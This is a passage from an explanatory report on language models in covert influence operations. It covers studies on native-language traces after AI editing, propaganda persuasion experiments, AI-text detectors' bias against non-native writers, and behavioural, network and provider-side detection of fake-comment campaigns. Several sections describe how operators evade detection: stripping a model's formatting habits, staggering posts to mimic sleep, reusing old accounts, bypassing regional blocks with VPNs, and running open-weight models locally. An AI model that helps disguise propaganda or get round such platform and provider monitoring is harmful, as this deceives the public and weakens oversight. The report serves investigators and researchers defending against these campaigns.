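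Most of the weaknesses are in pictures, voices and websites rather than grammar. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention poor grammar in a general list of faults and again for Spamouflage's scripts. Falsos Amigos's writing was faulty because it was too florid, not because it was incorrect.

OpenAI and Graphika may well both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation's staff used to write 100 English comments a day, 30 of them with mistakes, and that with a model they now post 1,000 a day, 50 of them with mistakes. The share of comments with mistakes has fallen from 30% to 5%, but readers come across 50 bad comments a day instead of 30. An operation that starts posting in Polish when none of its staff can read it also adds bad Polish where there was none.

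Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* disagrees with Graphika more directly. The company, an American contractor, trained software to find fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts' output halved. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used rose from two to six. The company concluded that operators were probably using AI to translate and improve their posts, not to produce more of them. It inferred this from changes in behaviour, which are poor evidence about grammar. It also left out accounts created to spread a single story, so it would have missed some of the low-quality, disposable material that Graphika described.

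### Where the Burke Institute's mistakes were

The International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, fits the forecast better. Its operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian and used it to write posts promoting the institute's articles. They also used it to reply to real users of the newsletter site Substack, typically to ask them to follow the institute. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). OpenAI published several of the campaign's language mistakes but did not trace any of them to ChatGPT.

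The phrase "Svetofor coalition", which uses a Slavic word for a traffic light, appeared in an article on the institute's website. OpenAI's models had not generated the website's articles, many of which were stolen. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

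The website's reports on individual countries did not come from OpenAI's models either. OpenAI quoted them for their polemical tone, but their English is also odd. One report calls Germany "it" in one sentence and "she" in the next, and the Russian word for Germany is feminine. Another describes the result that a manager from the Rothschild bank "must have given" France, which looks like a literal translation of a Russian phrase meaning "was bound to give". Neither oddity is strong evidence alone, since some English writers still call countries "she".

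The case of "American Observer", the Telegram channel with the "unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", is less clear. One of the ChatGPT users generated the channel's profile picture and repeatedly asked for summaries of its activity in Russian. OpenAI did not say who or what wrote the profile text. A model is unlikely to produce the word "hazzy" unprompted, so the text probably came from somewhere else, though this is a guess.

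A model corrects only the text that passes through it. An operator can have every comment corrected and still forget the profile, the website or the writing in a picture. Falsos Amigos made a similar mistake when it had AI rewrite articles from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. Someone who read only the Burke Institute's comments might have had no reason to suspect that a Russian was behind them, but following the links gave readers a better chance of noticing.

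Using ChatGPT also helped expose the operation, which qualifies the forecast that operations would become harder to discover. OpenAI's investigation began with social media posts that ChatGPT had generated, which led it to the website and the Telegram channels. In trying to sound less Russian, the operators had sent Russian prompts to a company that was looking for people like them. They would have avoided that risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

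### How much of a first language survives

Two studies from 2026 tested whether software can still identify a writer's first language after a language model has edited the text. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) used 450 essays by learners of English, 50 for each of nine first languages, with an average length of about 190 words. They compared the originals with four edited versions. Human experts made minimal corrections for one version, and specialised software did the same for another. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, for the other two. They told it to fix the grammar in one and to rewrite the text to sound natural and fluent in the other.

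They then removed names and nationalities and asked two larger models to pick each writer's first language from a list of nine. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The phrases in the table come from an essay by a Hindi speaker.

| Version | Example | Correct (GPT-4o) | Correct (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% | 75.6% |
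| Minimal correction by experts | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Minimal correction by software | The same | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Model told to fix the grammar | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Model told to rewrite | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% | 25.3% |

Correcting only the errors made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, so much of the evidence must lie in correct but unusual phrasing. The Hindi speaker kept opening sentences with "As we know", which is grammatically correct. The phrase resembles "As is known", the translated Russian opening that helped DFRLab show where a Secondary Infektion article came from. The model left "As we know" in the essay when it fixed the grammar. When it rewrote the essay, it dropped one of the phrases, and the software changed its answer from Hindi to Chinese.

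Models asked to fix the grammar removed much more than the errors. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports the same pattern. Human editors made small, targeted changes, while models asked to edit a text changed the whole of it and roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language. An operator who wants only the missing articles put back may therefore also have their other language habits thoroughly disguised.

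The software also became overconfident. On the rewritten essays, GPT-4o gave its chosen language an average probability of 56% but was right only 29% of the time. It often defaulted to Spanish, and Uluslu and colleagues suspect this is because the model associates generic learner's English with Spanish speakers, who are common in its training data. An investigator who ran such software on a polished comment would usually get a wrong answer.

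The writers in the other study were much more fluent. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, collected the abstracts of 1,200 papers in computational linguistics from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. They trained software to sort the papers by the author's first language into eight groups, including American and British English, Chinese, Japanese and French. They estimated each author's first language from name and workplace, so some labels will be wrong.

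For one of Utami and Sasano's two classifiers, the F1 score fell from 0.73 in the earliest period to 0.64 in the middle one and 0.62 in the latest. The last drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation became much better. The researchers acknowledge that other changes, such as a shift in research topics, could have contributed. Authors in the latest period may not have used a language model at all.

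A rewriting experiment avoided that problem. When models rewrote the abstracts from the earliest period, the same classifier's score fell from 0.73 to 0.46 or 0.37, depending on the model. The texts also shifted towards American English, which is useful to an operator posing as an American. After GPT-4o rewrote them, the classifier recognised only 11% of the British abstracts, down from 56%, while the share of American ones it recognised rose from 70% to 77%.

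Rewriting affected some signals more than others. Among authors from the earliest period, the software recognised 92% of the Chinese ones before GPT-4o rewrote their abstracts and 53% afterwards. But it also became less likely to label anyone else Chinese. The published figures imply that the likelihood ratio for a "Chinese" label rose from about 35 to about 75 after rewriting, while the ratio for French fell from about 25 to about 9. These are rough reconstructions, each based on about ten false positives at most. If the pattern holds elsewhere, software would miss many more Chinese writers after rewriting, but a "Chinese" label would be no weaker as evidence.

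Neither study included Russian speakers or used comments. The Internet Research Agency required forum comments to be at least 200 characters, perhaps 35 words, and a comment of that length offers far less evidence than an essay, even before editing. Both studies were about identifying which language a writer grew up with, but investigators more often need to know whether a supposed American is foreign at all, and only Utami and Sasano included native English speakers. Both studies also started with English drafts written by people. An operator who gives ChatGPT instructions in Russian never writes an English draft, so the only traces of Russian would be those that came through in the ideas or the translation.

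### Clean text and persuasion

Experiments support the claim that language models can write persuasive propaganda, but they give much less support to the idea that it persuades because it has fewer mistakes.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. They ran their survey in December 2021, so the results are a historical baseline. They chose six short articles from covert campaigns probably linked to the Russian or Iranian state, on subjects such as American drone strikes and a supposed Saudi promise to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three articles.

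The 8,221 American participants each read articles on two of the subjects and then rated how much they agreed with the main point. They gave their opinion on the other four without reading anything.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
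| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of those on each subject | 52.7% |

The propagandists' real articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of participants thought they were well written. Participants rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly for writing quality and were at least as likely to think the author's first language was English. However, the real articles still nearly doubled agreement with their claims, and raised it slightly more than GPT-3's unselected articles did.

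The better-written prompts come closest to a test of clean language. Goldstein and colleagues corrected the example articles, expecting better examples to produce better output, and agreement rose by about three percentage points. But they also replaced the propagandists' statement of the main point with their own plain-English version, so the gain may have come from a clearer argument. The 52.7% in the last row probably overstates how persuasive the model's articles are, because it counts only the article on each subject that persuaded the most participants, and the best of three usually owes its score partly to luck. To get the same result, a propagandist would have to pick the most persuasive article in advance or pay for a survey.

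Current models are far better than GPT-3, and Goldstein and colleagues expected their estimates to be a lower bound. A simple experiment is still missing, in which some readers see a comment with its mistakes, others see the same comment without them, and researchers compare their opinions afterwards.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation that adopted AI partway through. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September, the wording became original, although the facts and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One of that day's articles ended with a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. A few later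 articles included notes about the model's instructions, such as a request for a cynical tone towards NATO.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared against the busier period before that. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, because the operators could now take an article from a mainstream source such as Fox News and have the model add the slant.

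To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and tested them on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main points. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by about 1% of the scale, which was not significant either.

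Wack and colleagues showed that DC Weekly could produce much more with a language model without a noticeable loss of persuasiveness. That is useful to an operator, but it does not show that fewer errors persuade more people. The site's older articles came from established outlets, whose writers presumably wrote well, so the model had no non-native English to correct. A troll factory whose comments were full of mistakes might gain more from a model, but nobody has published a similar before-and-after study of one.

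### The audience problem

The claim that models bring larger audiences has the least support. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report got above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo said in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) that getting a campaign into the mainstream was still the hardest part. Michigan Public reported that some of the few real people who responded called the posts fake.

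The accounts that Two Six Technologies followed did little better in the next two years, despite their extra languages and pictures. A typical one received a single like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year the company also found about 15 pro-Russian accounts that averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post and had tens of thousands of followers each. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts had original content, compared with 10% across all the fake accounts. Original writing may have helped attract those followers, or the operators may have given their best material to the accounts that already had them. Some of the reactions came from other fake accounts.

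DC Weekly reached a large audience despite leaving a language model's notes in some of its articles. It helped spread a false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated the story on social media, including members of the US Congress. The site's rewritten news articles probably served mainly to make it look real. People wanted to share the yacht story, and a few stray notes in other articles evidently didn't deter them.

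Shadow Play's channels accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of genuine engagement. More recent AI videos have engaged viewers better. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels with invented commentators or fake versions of real ones, and some viewers left comments and questions. One invented commentator appeared on 154 channels and became a meme. Much of the commentary was factual, though criticism of the West and praise for China were recurring themes. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators, some of whom may simply have wanted advertising money.

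## What investigators use when the grammar is clean

A language model that corrects an operator's mistakes can leave patterns of its own in the text. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) measured some of these patterns by having OpenAI and Meta models write posts on 11 divisive subjects, including Brexit and abortion, and comparing them with 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022. The models' posts were longer and more repetitive, with more hashtags and far more emojis. They rarely contained links or mentioned other users.

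Punctuation is the best-known habit. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation it called "Nine-emdash Line". The name combines the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, with the em dash, a long dash that many readers take as a sign of ChatGPT. A dash is poor evidence, because novelists and journalists used it long before chatbots did and anyone can delete it. When OpenAI later looked for connections between this operation and "Tech and Tariffs", it relied on pictures instead. One X account had posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that "Nine-emdash Line" accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

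Leftover instructions are much better evidence. The instruction in DC Weekly to use a cynical tone towards NATO showed both that a model had written the article and what slant its user wanted. But a chatbot's opening line, such as "Here is a more polished version", shows only that the writer had help, because an honest user can also paste one into a comment by accident.

Some operators try to remove the signs that a model wrote their text. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting habits. An operator in Kenya ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told the model to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

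Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether a commenter is who they claim to be, which is what investigators most want to know. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators use a model for 90% of their comments and genuine users for 10% of theirs. AI traces are then nine times as common in operators' comments, a likelihood ratio of 9. If genuine users start polishing their comments with a model and their share rises to 45%, the ratio falls to 2, even though the detector still makes no mistakes. People who write in a second language have the most reason to polish, so immigrants whose grammar once drew suspicion may now be suspected because they used a model to correct it.

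### Detectors and second-language writers

Real detectors make mistakes, and early ones made most of them with foreign writers. Many relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)

If a model gave every word in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity would be 4; at one in 50, it would be 50. Models tend to use likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

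*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

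The researchers then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker, and the average share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose to 57%. The detectors therefore flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-written after an AI had rewritten them. Liang and colleagues pointed out that foreign writers might need AI tools to avoid false accusations of using AI.

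The test was small, and most of its detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on a much larger set of 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers. They tested both the drafts and the versions corrected by a human editor at the company Wordvice, where one of the three researchers works. The table shows the share of documents that five of the detectors wrongly flagged. It covers documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use.

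| Detector | Original drafts | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag text as AI-written and MAGE less likely, so both were reacting partly to style. Park and colleagues used the detectors' default settings, which may explain why Log-rank flagged everything. Binoculars' score of zero looks excellent, but it doesn't by itself show that the detector can find AI writing, because one that never flagged anything would also score zero.

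Commercial detectors do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source one on reviews, news, blogs, novels and CVs. All three wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Open-source software wrongly flagged up to 78%, according to a 2025 brief of the same title from the university's BFI. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. These results are far better than those of 2023, but a low average across all human writers could still hide a higher rate for foreign ones.

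Comments are also much shorter than most test documents. After the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin reported that its software treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Almost all comments are shorter than that. The Decoder reports that two of the three commercial detectors Jabarian and Imas tested performed poorly on very short samples.

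*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors did poorly on short passages and on AI sentences that people had edited. Epoch AI notes that Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Mixed" when they classify it as partly human. That label could accurately describe both an immigrant's corrected comment and an operator's edited draft.

The best detector that Dawkins and colleagues tested on tweets was up to 99% accurate when it had trained on output from the same standard models that wrote them. Accuracy fell sharply on tweets from models that the researchers had trained further on real tweets and that the detector had never seen. People did no better on posts from one of these models, as 250 participants were right about 54% of the time, barely above guessing. AI detectors are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious news site's long articles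 than for judging the comments below them.

### Timing, targets and repeated text

People who are paid to post comments behave differently from ordinary users, however good their English is. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, by Ezzeddine and colleagues (2023), used this difference to detect Russian trolls from the 2016 American election. The software classified accounts by their sequences of actions, such as posting and sharing, and by other users' reactions, without using the text of the posts. It separated trolls from ordinary users with an AUC of 91%.

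AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of trolls the software catches against the share of ordinary users it wrongly flags, at each threshold for suspicion. An AUC of 91% means a randomly chosen troll gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary user 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A platform also has to choose a threshold, and the AUC alone isn't enough to work out how many false positives that will cause. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, software with an AUC of 91% would wrongly flag about 11% of ordinary users to catch three-quarters of the trolls. The real curves may look quite different. But because trolls are so rare, even a much lower false-positive rate would leave a platform with far more false alarms than trolls.

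Comparing accounts with each other can produce stronger evidence than judging them one at a time. Wackenreuther and colleagues compared accounts for the study that European public broadcasters published in July 2026. They collected at least 17.5 million comments from the broadcasters' own pages, mostly on Instagram, and used network analysis to find groups of closely connected accounts. Journalists then examined those accounts' posts, posting times and profiles.

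The clearest case was on 24 January 2026, during protests in Iran. Under a post by the German news programme Tagesschau, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence, wishing harsh punishment on every demonstrator. Over 190 of the comments arrived within one minute. Strangers would not all type the same sentence that quickly, so software almost certainly posted the comments. The accounts were new, had posted little and showed signs of being in India, which is consistent with a commercial service that sells fake engagement.

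Account creation dates helped France 24 investigate a campaign that blamed Thailand during its border conflict with Cambodia in July 2025. The campaign included about 7,000 comments on France 24's Facebook page. Around 100 of the accounts had been opened on the same day, and about 1,000 of the comments came less than five seconds apart. Many of the accounts followed a page affiliated with Cambodia's ruling party, but France 24 could not establish a direct link.

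These methods also pick up real people. The largest coordinated group in the data supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Its members posted tens of thousands of comments, and one appeal appeared hundreds of times almost unchanged. Most of the broadcasters that examined the group concluded that the majority were probably real Iranians living abroad, who had apparently copied the text from messaging channels. Exiles who paste a slogan under their own names are taking part in a campaign without deceiving anyone about who they are.

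Tagesschau found what looked like automated posting within the same movement. The posts appeared minutes apart, and almost all contained the words "King Reza Pahlavi". Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation expert at the University of Toronto, described a "gray area" of accounts that were probably real but highly coordinated. Timing can separate the software from the exiles, but it helps less with people who post by hand when an organiser asks them to.

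One typing error survived all this copying. The hashtag #DigitalBlackoutIran circulated with a small "l" in place of the capital "I", which looks almost identical on screen. The misspelled version appeared on the pages of at least six broadcasters, and the Austrian broadcaster ORF also found it on Telegram. Like the Iranian operation's "U.S. navay", the mistake suggests a common source, but it doesn't show who that source was or whether the people who pasted the hashtag were genuine.

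The broadcasters' article doesn't explain how similar two accounts had to be for the analysis to connect them, and it gives no error rate, so outsiders can't estimate how many genuine groups the method would wrongly flag. The data also lacks some abusive comments that moderation filters had already blocked. Some of the pro-Pahlavi accounts changed their names within two weeks, and their owners later deleted some of the posts. The investigation didn't determine who was behind any of the networks.

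Searching for repeated text also tends to find the crude operations. An operator who uses a language model to give every account its own wording won't turn up in a search for identical sentences. Many operators still reuse text. Tom Wannenmacher of the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama found 37 suspicious profiles in about an hour (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Antisemitische Kommentare*). They were posting the same antisemitic template under changing names, even beneath a picture of a football shirt. In November, he documented 246 similar comments whose supposed authors said they were Israeli Jews who had been beaten for refusing to wear a kippah (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Facebook*). One plea for help appeared word for word under 13 names.

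Shared targets are harder to disguise than shared wording, because an operation has to talk about whatever its client cares about. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026) describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with the chip company Nvidia in arguments over exports to China. Dozens of them had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, an advocate of export limits. Six made the same point about Nvidia's latest chips in nearly the same words.

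The accounts argued with McGuire, as anyone who follows American technology policy might, but they also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war. That is an unusual combination of interests for accounts posing as an American nurse's aide or a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of the accounts as in the United States, but warned on nearly all of those that the location might be inaccurate. Honest VPN users can get the same warning, so it is only supporting evidence. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it was trying to find the source of the accounts and had not succeeded.

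Operators can change their behaviour as well as their language. Two Six Technologies found that fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X now post more slowly than in 2024. More of the pro-Russian accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person's account would while they slept. Operators also reuse old accounts for new campaigns, which makes creation dates less informative. One account from 2024 that claimed to be American later shared a smear video about Armenia's prime minister during the country's elections.

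These changes limit the operator, because an account that has to appear to sleep posts less. The accounts' output fell by half between 2024 and 2026, though Two Six Technologies did not show that the pauses caused the drop. The company's detection models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts they flagged was a false positive.

### What the model's provider sees

A social media company usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating. The language model's provider can see it earlier, while the operators are choosing targets and writing instructions. The provider usually can't see what happens to the text after it leaves the service, so investigators have to match the prompts with what appears elsewhere.

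The case of LKM Company, a French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Anthropic detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had adjusted the tone for each region but had not staggered publication. Anyone watching the sites could have noticed this without knowing which model wrote the articles.

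The agency registered the domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on the same infrastructure. Most of the more than 250 X accounts that posted comments were created that June and July, and many had AI-generated profile photos. Anthropic could see that a single account on its service was sending the requests. An identifier for the shared software linked that account to the sites, which looked independent to readers.

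It was harder to find out who had paid, and Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. It thought the activity might reflect the interests of clients with a stake in the conflict, because 318 articles were about Congo and typically supported its government. But those were less than 4% of the network's articles, which numbered at least 8,913, so the count alone is weak evidence of a Congolese client. The network's followers on X are slightly better evidence, because most of the fake personas following its accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo.

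Other operators have disclosed more about themselves. People working for three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran. They named their institutions, jobs and locations in their conversations. Some of their documents carried official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of several people involved. A user in another operation kept a file of standing instructions that named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers. Anthropic linked that operation with high confidence to Emirati government officials.

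Operators may disclose so much because a model writes a better work report if they explain what the work is and who will read it. In "Tech and Tariffs", for example, users ordered comments and also asked for assessments of the risks to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitions to the authorities and traffic enforcement. Those requests were among OpenAI's reasons for suspecting a connection to the police.

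The language a user writes prompts in is weaker evidence than a work report. It suggests where the user grew up or whom they work with, but not who pays them. At the International Burke Institute, Russian prompts helped show where the operators came from but did not reveal their employer. But work reports contain boasts. The Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

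Outsiders can't check the prompts, but they can check the domains and account names that the companies publish. Those checks may confirm that a network exists but not who ran it. The companies' own records can also fail to show whether the material reached an audience. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines in support of the Awami League party. His records contained the remark that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but could not identify all the channels that carried his work.

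Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about a user who had returned to its service after a ban. A user who switches companies may therefore still be caught, provided both companies are looking and are willing to share information.

### Fewer staff, fewer witnesses?

Former employees' accounts and clients' invoices can expose a troll factory even when its posts contain no language mistakes. Lyudmila Savchuk's documents would have exposed the Internet Research Agency just as well if every comment had been in perfect Russian. Leaks can also help investigators interpret other evidence. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a system advertised in a brochure from the surveillance company S2T, which it had found in files leaked from the Colombian military. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an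 account that was building a very similar system and preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts.

Outsiders have also led AI companies to operations the companies had missed. Anthropic first identified the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The project's reporting also confirmed the identities of people involved.

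Investigators can also get information from people who buy fake comments. ORF investigated more than 180 fake accounts that had moved from criticising Israel's war in Gaza to antisemitic abuse. Its journalists followed the accounts to other Instagram pages and found an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency, as Wackenreuther and colleagues report. The influencer could explain how the business worked, but not who had ordered the antisemitic comments.

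If language models let operations manage with fewer people, there will be fewer potential whistle-blowers. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that at least one does so is 98% with 400 employees, 18% with 20 and 2% with two. Undercover reporting would become harder still. Savchuk and the Fontanka reporter got into their troll factories because the organisers were hiring in bulk and barely checked applicants. A man working alone in a Bangladeshi district isn't hiring, so a reporter couldn't get in that way.

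Staff cuts of this kind have already happened in surveillance, a related field. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This shows that a state body will cut staff when a model can do the work.

However, the people who remain may know much more. Commenters in St. Petersburg saw only their own desk's instructions, while someone who runs an entire operation from one computer may have the instructions, the account passwords and the client's messages. AI systems also create new records. One network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group gave a shared AI agent long-term memory files containing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Investigators with a stolen copy of those files would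 learn more about that operation than most of the St. Petersburg witnesses could tell them about theirs.

Many operations still need a lot of people. The Moldovan network taught its recruits to use ChatGPT and still paid hundreds of them to post, which is how undercover reporters got in. "Dark Clark" had real employees in Latin America. Where teams are smaller, fewer disillusioned writers will probably come forward, so investigators may depend more on hackers, clients and people at the edge of an operation.

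### Models on the operator's own computer

Open-weight models create the biggest gap in this evidence, because an operator who runs one locally leaves no prompts or work reports for an AI company to find. The operator can also train the model further on real posts, and detectors did badly against models trained this way in Dawkins and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI says the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations", which it described earlier in 2026, emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local computers. Yet the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" used an American company's model to write about American AI, and OpenAI could not determine why. They may have chosen ChatGPT partly for convenience, or because they preferred its English. It is also possible that their colleagues were using local models and nobody outside has noticed.

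That possibility makes the public record hard to interpret. Operators who use commercial models are much more likely to appear in an AI company's report, so a fall in reported cases could mean that operations are stopping or that they are moving to local models.

Switching to an open-weight model would not have hidden the French agency's network. Its sites would still have published matching articles within three minutes, and its domains and commenting accounts would still have appeared within a few weeks of each other. Outsiders could probably have found the network from this timing, but without the Claude account they would have had more trouble connecting it to a particular company.

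A social media platform would also have private evidence, such as IP addresses and links between accounts. Reddit and Meta used such data to identify Russian networks before language models could write a convincing comment. This evidence helps less when operators hide their locations and keep their accounts separate, and outside researchers usually can't inspect it.

OpenAI has investigated some accounts whose text apparently did not come from its models. From late 2025, a group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. They repeatedly shared posts from "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were at most a few months old and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently.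 OpenAI concluded that both groups were probably part of one operation. It could make the connection because it already knew the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts from their use of ChatGPT. It would not have had that starting point if the operation had never used a commercial model.
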